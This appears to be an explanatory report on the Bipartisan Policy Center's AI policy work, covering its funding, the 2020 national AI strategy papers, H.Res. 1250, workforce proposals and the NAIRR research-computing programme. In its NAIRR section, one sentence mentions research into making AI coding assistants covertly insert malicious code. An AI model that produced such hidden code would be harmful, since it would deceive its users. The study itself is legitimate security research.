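# The Bipartisan Policy Center's publications on US federal AI legislation and governance

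## What the Bipartisan Policy Center is and how it works with Congress

The Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) is a nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C., that writes policy proposals for the US Congress and federal agencies and seeks support for them from both major parties. Four former Senate majority leaders founded it in 2007: the Republicans Howard Baker and Bob Dole and the Democrats Tom Daschle and George Mitchell. Most of its work is on subjects such as housing, health care, energy and the federal budget. Since late 2019 it has also published work on artificial intelligence (AI), including a national strategy written with two members of Congress and advice on jobs, computing power for researchers, and AI rules.

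The web page for BPC's AI project, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists the questions its staff want to answer: how AI can promote fairness, how regulation can change without stifling innovation, what will protect privacy, what future jobs will look like and how the United States can stay ahead. Few people in either party would object to these questions, but there is disagreement about the answers. BPC looks for answers in a way it was already using before it became interested in AI.

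### From an energy commission to a think tank

BPC grew out of the National Commission on Energy Policy, a group of about eighteen energy experts and political figures that started in 2002. Jason Grumet, BPC's first president, wanted members so different that they might agree on nothing, because if they did agree, the surprise might lead Washington to consider a new idea. The commission published its recommendations just as Congress was taking up the 2005 energy bill, and Grumet (2009) recalled in *Interview with Jason Grumet by Brien Williams*, an oral history, that they had some visible influence on it. He then persuaded the commission's funders to let him spend some of their money on other subjects, and recruited the senators. Mitchell joined last, after Grumet sought him out at a conference in New York.

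The four founders sat on an advisory board and did not run the organisation. A separate board held legal and financial responsibility. Grumet compared the founders to a coach who picks the team, hands over the game plan and reads a magazine until the ninth inning. The exception was health care, where they worked through drafts themselves in many calls and meetings. Mitchell then left for a government post, and the other three finished the bargaining. Mostly, the founders gave the new organisation credibility, which attracted other well-known people.

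Margaret Spellings, education secretary under George W. Bush, has led the Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) since September 2023. BPC announced her appointment in *Margaret Spellings Named New BPC President and CEO*. Henry Cisneros, housing secretary under Bill Clinton, chaired the board in 2024. BPC has also taken on two former members of Congress, Republican Roy Blunt and Democrat Val Demings, as executive fellows.

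### Bipartisan, as opposed to neutral

Grumet distinguished bipartisan work from nonpartisan work. If twenty people without party ties write a report, he said, almost nobody in Washington cares. BPC instead brings together people with firm, opposing views and asks them to bargain. Grumet called partisanship "the engine of a democracy" and thought Congress lacked dealmakers more than it lacked centrists.

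A deal of this kind doesn't have to be a midpoint between two opinions. In 2009 Democrats and Republicans were fighting over the "public option", a government health insurance plan that would compete with private insurers. A midpoint might have been a smaller public plan for the whole country. BPC's health report instead proposed that each state decide whether to opt in. Supporters could have the plan in states that wanted it, and opponents could keep it out of their own states, without anyone changing their mind about its merits.

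The Senate's draft at the time had states opting out instead, and Grumet expected it to move towards BPC's version, but Congress dropped the public option and passed the health law in 2010 without any Republican votes. Grumet said such proposals are often poorly received because BPC tends to publish a fair version of the deal before the two sides have finished fighting, "which tends to annoy everybody". He thought that, on balance, doing so still speeds up good policy. He also said many people worried that the health bill, if it passed without some support from both parties, could prove fragile when the government had to carry it out. *Vice President, Health Policy*, a BPC job notice, expresses the same idea in the phrase "passable, durable laws".

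The two parties could strike more than one bargain on AI. Daniel Castro's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) describes two possible alliances. One would join progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to curb the big technology companies and slow AI development. The other would join pragmatic members of both parties who want faster adoption and American leadership. Both alliances would be bipartisan, but they would write nearly opposite laws, so it matters which Democrats and which Republicans support an AI proposal.

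### BPC Action and the money

BPC is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts, and in return the law bars BPC from backing candidates and limits how much it may lobby. BPC has a sister organisation for lobbying, BPC Action, which is a "social welfare" group under section 501(c)(4). Donors to BPC Action get no deduction, but the group faces no comparable limit on lobbying. Its stated mission is to promote policy principles that BPC has developed, according to its 2024 tax return as reproduced by Civic Intelligence.

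BPC Action was formerly called the Bipartisan Policy Center Advocacy Network (BPCAN). In *Bipartisan Policy Center*, the climate news site DeSmog quotes an old BPC annual report on how the two groups divided their work: "BPC impacts the public dialogue and then BPCAN influences the policy outcomes." DeSmog reports that BPC Action spent about $1.4 million on lobbying in 2016 and $2 million in 2020. It also mistakenly calls BPC Action a political action committee, which is a group that raises money for election campaigns. ProPublica's *Bipartisan Policy Center Action Inc* lists BPC Action as a social welfare organisation.

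BPC and BPC Action are legally separate but closely linked. Spellings received a fifth of her 2023 base pay from organisations related to BPC, according to ProPublica's *Bipartisan Policy Center Inc*, a digest of the think tank's tax returns. Candi Wolff, head of government affairs at Citigroup, chaired BPC Action's board in 2024, which gave her a seat on BPC's board.

In 2023 BPC took in $31.2 million, about 91% of it from contributions, and spent $36.4 million. It also ran a deficit in 2022, after an $18 million surplus in 2021. Nonprofits often show this pattern when they record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it, so the deficits don't necessarily indicate financial trouble. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives 2024 revenue of $35.7 million and spending of $34.3 million, both before the audit. Impala's *Bipartisan Policy Center Inc*,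 a database entry, lists revenue of $37.8 million and spending of $35.4 million for the same year. BPC Action is much smaller, with revenue and spending of about $4.9 million each in 2024.

Foundations, companies, trade associations and individuals fund BPC. It publishes donors' names in bands by size of gift, and several 2024 donors have a direct interest in AI policy. Google gave $1 million or more, the top band, as did foundations such as Hewlett and Robert Wood Johnson. Amazon gave between $500,000 and $999,999, the chipmaker NVIDIA between $50,000 and $99,999, and OpenAI between $10,000 and $24,999. The bands do not separate gifts for AI work from other gifts. Some companies are also tied to BPC through its councils. The housing programme has an Executive Council with corporate backing, and Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, was a member of BPC's President's Council when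 Google sponsored its AI training.

### The dispute over corporate funding

The best-documented attack on BPC's method came in August 2013 from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. Its press release, *Bipartisan Policy Center’s Financial Policy Initiative Dominated by Individuals Tied to Big* (2013), pointed out that BPC had started a project on financial regulation in 2012, the same year the American Bankers Association and Citigroup became major contributors. Public Citizen said that most of the project's expert group had ties to banks and that its recommendations suited the banks.

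John Coffee, a Columbia law professor and one of the few outsiders in the group, had resigned. He had no complaint about the balance of Democrats and Republicans. He told the Washington Post that the division that mattered was between "the financial services party and the reform party", and that the panel was unbalanced in that respect. Thomas Jackson, another academic on the project, disagreed. DePillis (2013) reported in *Critics question the impartiality of nonprofit* that Jackson never felt colleagues were resisting his ideas for the sake of their clients.

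Grumet answered that a California foundation had paid for the project and that the two banking donors supplied less than 2% of BPC's funding. He told DePillis that nobody writes a $100,000 cheque without caring about the issue, and that BPC therefore takes money from many sides, names its donors and lets their interests clash. In a written reply in The Hill's *Consumer advocacy group takes issue with Bipartisan Policy Center’s financial reform team*, BPC accused Public Citizen of quoting selectively. It added that critics either praise its process or see special interests at work, depending on whether they like the result.

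Some of Public Citizen's evidence is thin. It objected to a BPC study which found that the Senate took longer to confirm sole directors of agencies than members of commissions. The finding helped banks, which wanted a commission to run the new consumer finance agency. But the study rested on data and, as The Hill noted, drew no conclusion about how Congress should organise that agency. CLMR's *Volcker Overruled?* (2013) is more awkward for BPC. It reported that BPC's advocacy arm and several large banks, including a BPC donor, were using the same lobbying firm on the same financial reform law.

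Grumet's defence is a fairly good answer to the charge that donors buy conclusions, but it doesn't answer Coffee's objection. A panel can have equal numbers from each party and still consist mostly of people who work for the industry under discussion. This remains an open question for AI, where the companies that would have to follow the rules also give money to BPC.

### How advice reaches Congress

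A bill is a draft law. It becomes law when the House of Representatives and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Most bills never get out of committee, and any that has not passed by the end of a two-year Congress lapses. Congress usually funds programmes through appropriations bills, which are separate from the laws that create them.

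A House resolution, labeled H.Res. and a number, can record an opinion or govern the House's own business. It doesn't create law or involve the Senate or the president. Federal agencies, which carry out the laws, request comments by publishing a set of questions or a draft rule, and anyone may respond. An agency must consider the significant comments if it is making a binding rule, but it doesn't have to act on them if it is only gathering information.

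Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The Constitution ranks federal law above state law, so Congress can override some or all state rules on a subject. States have passed their own AI laws, and BPC advises Congress on questions including whether a federal law should preempt them.

BPC's AI publications suit different stages of this process. White papers are long, carry recommendations and are most useful before anyone has drafted a bill. Explainers are short and set out a bill, a technology or a policy question for a staff member who may have to brief a lawmaker the same day. Blog posts let BPC's staff respond quickly to news, and comment letters go to agencies that have asked for views. Events bring together lawmakers, officials and executives. BPC held 47 of them in 2024, across all its subjects. At one, Spellings interviewed NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to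 mark the start of a BPC project on AI and energy. NVIDIA was also a BPC donor that year. AI is not one of the six programmes in the annual report, where it comes up mainly under energy and health.

An example from energy policy shows this process from publication to committee vote. In January 2024, BPC published options for speeding up permits for energy projects. According to BPC, several of them went into a Senate bill, BPC Action pushed hard for it, and the committee approved it 15 to 4. The bill did not become law.

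### AI 101

Staff training is the most indirect of these activities. Congress created its own technology advisory office, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972. The office produced about 750 reports over 23 years, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, before Congress stopped funding it. Universities and think tanks now do some of the work of teaching Congress about technology.

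The Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) launched a course called AI 101 in March 2024. It is for congressional and committee staff, especially those who do not work directly on AI legislation, according to The Hill's *Bipartisan Policy Center to launch Google-backed ‘AI 101’ for Congress*. BPC announced workshops and a website with materials that staff could use at any time. The curriculum covers the history of AI, common terms, and the differences between concepts that people often confuse, such as AI, machine learning and big data. BPC's staff had used a similar outline in October 2023 in the slides for *Presentation to Research America on AI*.

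Carnegie Mellon University was among the institutions that advised on the curriculum, and Google was the lead financial sponsor. A sponsor has less to gain from a lesson on definitions than from a recommendation on regulation, but whoever designs the course still chooses which uses and dangers of AI a newcomer hears about first. Walker welcomed the course and said that people needed easier ways to learn about and use AI tools, which Google sells.

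If BPC has briefed several hundred congressional staff on AI, that would be good evidence of access, since busy offices do not send people to sessions they think worthless, but little evidence of influence. Given the intended audience of BPC's course, AI 101, many of those staff would never work on an AI bill, and some would have learned the same things elsewhere. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, brought 28 staffers to its campus for a three-day boot camp, and MIT scheduled a briefing for House and Senate staff in April 2026, also called AI 101.

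The annual report also lists 2024 totals for all subjects combined: more than 1,700 meetings with congressional offices, more than 260 requests for technical assistance, and more than 200 bills introduced. The requests are probably the most telling, because each came from somebody in Congress who wanted BPC's help. The number of bills is harder to interpret because it does not distinguish bills that BPC helped draft from those it merely liked. Tracing BPC's influence on a particular bill or resolution requires comparing the text with BPC's earlier recommendations and checking who else was recommending the same thing.

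## The 2020 national AI strategy written with two members of Congress

BPC's first AI project led to a House resolution, which can be compared with the recommendations BPC had published a few months earlier. BPC worked on the project with Representatives Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat. In 2018 Hurd chaired a House subcommittee on information technology and Kelly was its senior Democrat. They held hearings on AI and published a paper, *Rise of the Machines*, which warned that the United States could not keep its lead in AI without political leadership from Congress and the executive branch.

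Hurd announced the project at a Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) event in October 2019, according to *BPC Announces New AI Initiative*. Kelly said she joined because she and Hurd had worked well together before. The Obama and Trump administrations had both issued AI plans for the executive branch, and BPC wanted one for Congress.

Over the following year BPC held about six meetings and heard from more than 80 organisations and individuals, Grumet said in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *An AI National Strategy for Congress* (2020), the transcript of an online event. He added that some people thought Congress didn't yet understand AI well enough to be partisan about it. Hurd thought this was an opportunity. He said members of both parties already saw China as a threat and wanted America to stay ahead in advanced technology.

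Four white papers came out in the summer of 2020. The first covered the workforce. BPC wrote the second, on national security, with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It wrote the third, on research and development, with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank. The fourth, on ethics, appeared on 25 August, the day of the online event.

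### The national security paper

In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020), the Bipartisan Policy Center and CSET argued that the armed forces should use more AI, but that machine learning was too unreliable for most combat uses. The Pentagon usually tests software thoroughly before deployment, which works for programs that follow rules people wrote. A machine learning system finds its own patterns in data and has too many possible outputs to check them all in advance. It can also fail in odd ways when given unfamiliar inputs, and even experts struggle to explain why.

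BPC and CSET advised defence and intelligence agencies to concentrate on uses where a mistake would not endanger anyone, such as office administration, until AI systems were far more reliable, secure and interpretable. They wanted Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to lead work on better tests. They also asked military lawyers to work out who is accountable in a court-martial when an autonomous system does harm.

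They recommended common AI standards with allies and limited talks with China and Russia. The talks would cover AI safety and crisis communication, to keep a malfunctioning system from starting a fight neither side wanted.

Their most detailed advice was about computer chips. China could not build the machines that make advanced chips, and most of the specialised ones came from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Export rules already covered many of these machines, but officials had approved most licences case by case. By then, China could make chips as advanced as 14 nanometres (a smaller number means a more advanced chip). BPC and CSET wanted the three governments to refuse licences by default. They calculated that consistent refusals would restrict China to 65-nanometre chips, and that AI would cost 25 times more on these than on the best 5-nanometre ones.

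The paper has 25 numbered recommendations, although on BPC's website numbers 13 and 15 are the same text.

### The ethics paper

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *AI and Ethics* opens with a hospital that uses AI to diagnose patients and suggest what resources each should get. BPC asks whether the system should ever make the final decision, how it should weigh saving lives against improving the lives of dying patients, and what the hospital should do if the system turns out to be biased.

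BPC did not try to answer these questions for every industry. It proposed more federal research on bias, fairness and privacy, and more diversity among the people who build AI. It favoured voluntary standards that companies, government and civil society would develop together. It said new regulation should build on existing regulation where possible and depend on how risky a particular use is. BPC also said AI and privacy are separate subjects, but lawmakers should consider AI when writing privacy law.

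Hurd explained the preference for existing law with an example. A bank teller may not discriminate when issuing a home loan, so an algorithm may not either. The argument is sensible, but somebody has to notice the discrimination, which is harder with an algorithm than with a teller. Hurd accepted this and said the housing department and the committees overseeing it would need people who understood AI.

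The Bipartisan Policy Center and privacy advocates disagreed about whether AI standards should be optional, which would let companies decline to adopt standards they expected to fail. *Bipartisan Policy Center Calls for AI Regulation, Data Privacy Law* (2020), a short notice from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), lists the ethics paper's calls for a federal privacy law, money for NIST to develop optional standards, and public datasets for testing AI. EPIC also wanted a privacy law, but it recommended mandatory minimum standards for AI.

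### Who advised BPC and who paid

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acknowledgements for AI Whitepapers* names 86 people who informed the papers or commented on them. Nine worked at CSET, more than at any other organisation. Google and IBM had four each, and NVIDIA had one. The list also includes officials from NIST, the Energy Department, the Pentagon's AI centre and the intelligence agencies.

BPC also consulted likely critics of the industry. They included Meredith Whittaker and two others from the AI Now Institute, a New York University centre that studies the social effects of AI. Three people came from the National Fair Housing Alliance, and one each from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. BPC notes that a name on the list "does not indicate an endorsement of the papers' findings". It doesn't specify who gave which advice,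 so readers can't tell from the page whether any of these groups changed a recommendation.

The list includes the offices of ten members of Congress, counting Hurd and Kelly, and only Hurd's is Republican, which is surprisingly lopsided for a bipartisan project. The list may well be incomplete. A BPC spokesman told the National Journal, for its article *Congress pushes piecemeal AI bills, two lawmakers press cohesive strategy*, that officials from the White House science office had taken part, but none are listed. Other Republicans may also have helped without being listed. Still, the list is better evidence of a wide range of expertise than of bargaining between the parties.

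BPC thanked nine companies for "generous financial support": Amazon, Bank of America, Cotiviti, IEM, Johnson & Johnson, KPMG, Palantir, Prudential and Workday. All but Cotiviti and KPMG also had staff on the list, 13 people in total. The AI Now Institute, the ACLU and the two civil rights groups had eight between them. Workday, which sells software for managing employees, had three. One of them, its policy head Chandler Morse, moderated the expert panel at the August event. Grumet introduced him as one of the "anchors in this process".

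Several of the recommendations suited the companies. A company that builds or uses AI would usually prefer voluntary standards to mandatory ones, and existing regulation to a new set of rules. The national security paper also recommends that the Pentagon pool money with allies for cloud computing, which Amazon sells, and use AI in logistics and other back-office work, which could mean contracts for several of the nine companies.

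Other recommendations fit the funders' interests less well. Palantir sells data software to the military and intelligence agencies, and the advice to keep machine learning out of dangerous settings would have closed part of that market for a while. A federal privacy law could have put new duties on most of the nine funders. The strict export controls would have mainly affected makers of chips and chip-making machines, and none of the funders sold those machines.

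Even the recommendations that suited the companies may not have resulted from their funding. In draft guidance from January 2020, the White House budget office had already told agencies to regulate AI according to risk, so BPC could have taken this idea from the government. Companies also tend to fund projects they expect to agree with. To show that a funder changed the papers, someone would need the drafts from before and after its comments.

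John Coffee had objected to who took part in BPC's financial panel, and this doesn't settle that objection. Some participants in the 2020 strategy did want tougher rules, but more came from the industry, which was also paying for the project.

### How the House adopted H.Res. 1250

Hurd and Kelly planned from the start to turn the work into a resolution. Hurd's reason was that an AI bill would have to get through many committees, each defending its own jurisdiction, whereas a resolution could set a general direction and leave the details to later bills.

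In September 2020, Hurd and Kelly introduced a concurrent resolution, which both chambers must adopt. The news site Ripon Advance gives its number as H.Con.Res. 116 and reports seven original cosponsors. BPC Action, the Bipartisan Policy Center's lobbying arm, applauded it on 16 September. Later that month, Hurd said that he and Kelly were "twisting arms" for more cosponsors, according to *National AI strategy resolution could pass during lame duck session* (Office of Rep. Robin Kelly, 2020). Time was short because Hurd was retiring from Congress at the end of the year.

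On 4 December Hurd introduced a new version, H.Res. 1250, which needed only the House's approval. It had eight cosponsors, four from each party, according to ProPublica's *H.RES.1250* (2020). The resolution went to six committees, which supports Hurd's point about jurisdiction. Four days later Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, asked the House to take it away from them and consider it at once. The Congressional Record reports no objection, and the House agreed to the resolution the same day without a roll-call vote.

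Like other House resolutions that record an opinion, H.Res. 1250 has no legal force. Because nobody asked for a recorded vote, its passage is also weak evidence of how many members had read it or supported its contents. In a 2021 letter to NIST, the Bipartisan Policy Center mistakenly called it a "concurrent resolution", which is a text meant for both chambers.

The official text of the U.S. House resolution, *Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives* (2020), lists five principles to guide the strategy. Four of them match the subjects of BPC's papers: the workforce, national security, research and development, and ethics, including bias, fairness and privacy. The section on the fifth, global leadership, is a single sentence saying that the United States should lead. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported in *National AI Strategy Bill Clears the House* that the resolution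 contains 78 actions.

### How much came from BPC's papers

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Comments to NTIA on AI Accountability* (2023), a letter to a Commerce Department agency, said that H.Res. 1250 had "incorporated" several of BPC's recommendations. The texts support this.

The clearest match is on talks with China and Russia. BPC and CSET had recommended exploring crisis communications with both countries to "reduce the likelihood of unintentional use" of AI systems and the risk of escalation. The resolution includes the same proposal, with the same quoted wording. The ethics paper called for voluntary standards that would create "shared conceptual foundations, terminology, and best practices", a phrase that also appears in the resolution. The resolution also kept a recommendation for "multilateral teams" of AI researchers, but changed "allied countries" to "like-minded countries".

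BPC and CSET wanted the military to hold back machine learning until it met "much higher standards of reliability, interpretability, and security". In the matching passage of the House resolution, this became "suitable standards of reliability, interoperability, and security". Interpretability means that people can understand why a system produced a particular result, while interoperability means that different systems can work together. Whether the word was changed on purpose or by mistake, the House lowered the standard and dropped the condition that people should be able to understand these systems before the military relies on them for critical tasks.

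The House resolution left out the most specific recommendations. The House called export controls important and asked for cooperation with allies against the misuse of AI, but did not ask anyone to refuse licences for chip-making machines. The research paper had proposed spending $25 billion a year on AI research by 2025, but the House asked only for more investment. A single member could have blocked the resolution on 8 December by objecting, so the sponsors had good reason to leave out anything contentious.

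BPC's claim is accurate, but "incorporated" could suggest that Congress read the papers and chose to adopt parts of them. In its acknowledgements, BPC thanks Hurd and Kelly for their guidance "throughout the entire drafting process". In a short speech to the House, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Kelly (2020) called the resolution "the culmination of over a year's work" with BPC. Hurd spoke of "our white paper". The same small group worked on both sets of texts, so it is unsurprising that they match. The matches show that BPC helped write the resolution, which is a form of influence, but they don't show that its arguments persuaded anyone outside the project.

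### The National AI Initiative Act

The National AI Initiative Act would be a better test because it is binding law. It took effect in January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI work, and required NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

BPC's 2023 letter lists the purposes of the Act alongside the five principles of H.Res. 1250, and the two overlap. NIST's voluntary framework also resembles what the ethics paper had recommended. But members of the House introduced the original bill, H.R. 6216, in March 2020, months before BPC published that paper. BPC's meetings, which involved congressional staff, had already started by then, so ideas could have passed from them to the bill's drafters. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and no provision of the Act can be confidently traced to BPC.

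Tracing is harder still because few people work on AI policy. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created to advise it. At BPC's August event, he said the commission's recommendations were very similar to BPC's, which showed either "common wisdom or common delusion". He then pointed out that two of his commissioners, Jason Matheny and Bob Work, were associated with CSET and CNAS, the two groups that had helped BPC write its papers.

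## Advice on jobs, skills and public computing for AI research

BPC's advice on jobs, to help people keep learning new skills, has changed little since 2020. It has offered much less for workers who lose their pay. It also called early for more public money for research and for powerful computers that universities could use. A federal programme now provides some of that computing, but other groups had asked for it before BPC did.

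### The 2020 workforce paper

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *AI and the Workforce* (2020) covers a shortage of people who can build AI systems and how those systems will affect everyone else's work.

Carmakers were competing with Silicon Valley for engineers, and universities were losing the people who train them. The share of new computer science PhDs going into industry had risen from 38% in the previous decade to 57%. BPC wanted the Labor Department to find out which AI skills companies needed and add them to O*NET, the federal database of occupations. It also proposed teaching grants for AI researchers and a trial that would let students spend Pell Grants, the main federal grants for low-income students, on a wider range of job training.

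More than half of the AI workforce in the United States was born abroad. BPC warned that long waits for green cards were driving foreign graduates away. Yet none of the paper's 25 numbered recommendations is about immigration, possibly because the parties were fighting bitterly over it in 2020.

For other workers, BPC started from the idea that a job is a series of tasks, some of which AI automates. Cash machines, for example, took over much of the cash handling in banks, but the number of tellers rose because they had more time for customers. BPC expected AI to automate routine tasks first and thought creative and social ones were safer.

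Its main proposal for these workers was the Lifelong Learning Account, which resembles a 401(k) retirement account. A worker pays in regularly, the employer matches the payments up to a yearly limit, and the worker spends the money on training with help from a career adviser. BPC also suggested a tax credit for employers that train their staff, because the tax code treated spending on research and equipment more generously than spending on training. The companies that paid for the 2020 papers could have benefited from that credit.

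The Bipartisan Policy Center acknowledged that budget shortfalls had ended several states' and cities' attempts at learning accounts. It also acknowledged a broad consensus that federal training programmes had failed to match training to the jobs available, and it recommended merging and modernising them. The paper's only recommendation on lost income is that federal policymakers regularly check whether training and safety-net programmes are adequate.

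### Advice after ChatGPT

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Workforce Resilience and Adaptability for the AI-Driven Economy*, published in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, recommends lifelong learning, skills that complement AI, and stronger AI governance. The governance is meant to address problems that training can't fix, such as biased systems and employers who use AI to monitor their staff. BPC argued that workers had to be adaptable because nobody could easily predict which skills would complement AI. That is reasonable, but the post names no training programme to expand and no sum to spend, so it gave Congress little to put in a bill.

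BPC then consulted experts from business, labour, civil society and universities for an explainer also titled *AI and the Workforce*. Many wanted the government to review whether safety-net programmes could cope with job losses from AI. Some worried that entry-level office jobs were especially vulnerable. BPC had agreed not to attribute remarks to individuals, so readers can't tell whether a particular view came from a union or an employer.

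In 2024 Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap for AI legislation. The Bipartisan Policy Center's response, *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate*, is most specific about the government's own staff. BPC suggested that AmeriCorps, the national service programme, take on AI literacy. It also suggested that agencies starting AI projects borrow employees who already knew the technology, and that the federal statistical agencies hire more people, since their staff were used to working with large amounts of data.

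For workers in general, BPC recommended internships, apprenticeships and new kinds of credentials. It again asked for an evaluation of the safety net. This time it also supported bipartisan bills to change immigration law and attract AI specialists.

### The Commission on the American Workforce

In February 2025, BPC launched its largest project on work, the Commission on the American Workforce, led by two former governors, Republican Bill Haslam and Democrat Deval Patrick. The American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute host a separate body with a similar name, the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce. That commission plans to publish its final report in 2027, according to City Colleges of Chicago's *AEI-Urban Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce* (2026).

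BPC's commission covered schools, colleges, childcare and benefits, and gave AI as one of several reasons for reform. Its report, *A Nation at Risk to a Nation at Work* (2026), is more pessimistic about AI than the 2020 paper. The commissioners argued that earlier technologies automated narrow tasks, which let workers retrain or move to comparable jobs. They wrote that AI replaces the formal knowledge young people bring to a first job, and does less damage to the judgement and relationships of experienced workers.

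They also cited estimates of automation from the consulting firm McKinsey, which they said had nearly doubled in two years, from 30% of US working hours to 57%. This comparison is shaky because the 30% was an estimate of how much work automation could affect by 2030, whereas the 57% is how much existing technology could automate now, whether or not employers use it that way.

The commission made 15 recommendations. It wanted a Talent Advisory Council in the White House, modelled on the National Security Council, to coordinate more than 150 federal education, training and childcare programmes that cost over $250 billion a year. It also wanted a new data system to help people see which courses lead to jobs. The timing was difficult because the Trump administration wanted to dismantle the Education Department and send education "back to the states", as Blad (2026) reported in Education Week.

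The commission revived the 2020 learning account as a "skill savings account". Workers, employers and the government could all pay in, and workers would keep the account when they changed jobs. The commission cited Maine, Washington and Indiana as examples of states that already had such accounts. In 2020, BPC had listed Maine and northeast Indiana among the places where learning accounts had stalled. The newer accounts may be better designed, but the commission's recommendation includes no results for them.

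In July 2026 BPC Action condensed the commission's ideas into a handout, *Learning and Working in the Age of AI*. The group asks policymakers to expand AI literacy in schools and workplaces, so that people know how to use AI and interpret its output. It also suggests that philanthropists could help fund the skills accounts.

### Training and lost income

None of the commission's 15 recommendations would replace the pay of someone who loses a job to AI. Some would improve other benefits, including paid family leave, childcare and Social Security. The commission noted that Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition, had been winding down since 2022, but did not recommend reviving it. The plan mentions the unemployment insurance system as a source of wage data. The Bipartisan Policy Center said the commission had not set out to reform every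 programme.

Other organisations have proposed direct help for workers who lose their jobs. The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centre-left think tank, would have the government temporarily cover part of the lost pay for someone like a 56-year-old who loses a job to automation and finds another at much lower pay. The National Employment Law Project's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* calls for better unemployment insurance before any wave of layoffs, and notes that bipartisan commissions have recommended improvements since 1980. BPC could therefore have taken up unemployment insurance without giving up its bipartisan approach.

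AI has not caused mass layoffs so far, which makes the gap less urgent. In Senate testimony in July 2026, Palagashvili warned against equating automated tasks with lost jobs. She said the clearest sign of trouble was that workers aged 22 to 25 were finding it harder to enter occupations highly exposed to AI. Two recent studies had found this, but neither found a broad rise in unemployment among exposed workers.

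The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* describes research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen using records from the payroll company ADP. They found that employment had fallen more for entry-level workers in AI-exposed occupations than for older workers in the same occupations. Atkinson and Yamco, whose work the institute also cites, traced the declines in exposed occupations to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs. But hiring had slowed across the economy, so AI may explain only part of the declines. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* adds that findings from current data are weak signals about the future.

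This evidence supports what the commission wrote about first jobs, but it makes the skill savings account look less useful. A 22-year-old who can't find a first job has no employer to pay into an account and little money to save. The commission's proposals for work experience during high school and college would probably help more, if employers offer enough places. Unemployment insurance would miss many of these people because it generally requires a work history. That insurance would matter much more if AI began to displace people in mid-career. BPC recommends retraining for those workers but doesn't propose any income support.

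GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills between March 2025 and March 2026 that aimed to assess or address AI's effects on work. In 2020, BPC had asked for regular assessments, but that doesn't show its request prompted any of these bills.

### The case for public research computing

*Cementing American Artificial Intelligence Leadership*, a 2020 research paper BPC wrote with the Center for a New American Security, argued that companies have little incentive to fund basic research, even when it could be very valuable, and that the government was doing less of it. Federal research spending had fallen from about 1.2% of GDP in 1976 to 0.7% in 2018.

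BPC and CNAS set a target of $25 billion a year for AI, about five times what the government planned to spend in 2020. That planned spending included roughly $4 billion for unclassified defence work and a request of nearly $1 billion for non-defence work. They called the target realistic because it equalled about 19% of the existing federal research budget. CNAS (2019) had proposed the same figure the previous December.

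BPC and CNAS also wrote that universities increasingly couldn't get the large datasets and computing power that machine learning had come to depend on, a problem that money alone would not have solved. In March 2020, Stanford's AI institute and the leaders of 22 universities had called for a task force to plan a "National Research Cloud", which would give academics affordable computing and access to government data. BPC and CNAS credited this proposal and urged Congress to convene the task force or a similar one. They also recommended grants to put clusters of graphics processing units, the chips that do much of the calculation in AI, within reach of rural areas.

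### How the NAIRR works

Congress ordered a study of the idea in the National AI Initiative Act. The resulting task force began work in June 2021, and its members included Fei-Fei Li, co-director of the Stanford institute. In its final report, the NAIRR Task Force (2023) warned that unequal access to computing and data was limiting who could do AI research and which ideas they could pursue. It recommended that Congress commit $2.6 billion, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

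The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, started a pilot in January 2024 without that money. President Biden had ordered the pilot, but Axios' *NSF launches AI research hub* (2024) reported that NSF was already short of funds and that Congress was reluctant to spend more. The pilot used existing agency resources and services donated by technology companies. NVIDIA pledged $30 million, mostly in computing, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits.

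Researchers, teachers and students can apply through the NAIRR's website. A successful applicant might receive time on a supercomputer, credits for a commercial cloud service, datasets or access to trained AI models. Teachers can get similar resources for their classes, and users can also get training and technical help. NSF leads the programme, and 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies and nonprofits contribute. The National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department run a section for sensitive data. NSF wants to make it easier for startups and small businesses to take part.

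NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes some of the projects. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR computers to study whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code while their output still looked normal. Researchers at Cornell tested whether AI could tie and untie knots in a simulation. They found that it did well on simple untying but worse as the knots became more complex.

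NSF reports that the NAIRR has supported more than 600 projects and 6,000 students across all 50 states. Tech Brew (2025) put the total at more than 400 research teams in September 2025. These numbers show that many people want the service, but don't measure how much computing each project received or how many projects could have gone ahead without it. By September 2025, NSF was inviting proposals for an Operations Center to turn the pilot into a lasting programme.

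### The CREATE AI Act and BPC's part in the campaign

The NAIRR pilot continued after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, and Trump's AI Action Plan supports the NAIRR. But a programme that depends on agency budgets and the president's support is easy to end. The CREATE AI Act would establish the NAIRR in law and give NSF a year to set it up. Under the pending House text, the director of the White House science office would chair a steering subcommittee. Congress would still have to fund the NAIRR each year.

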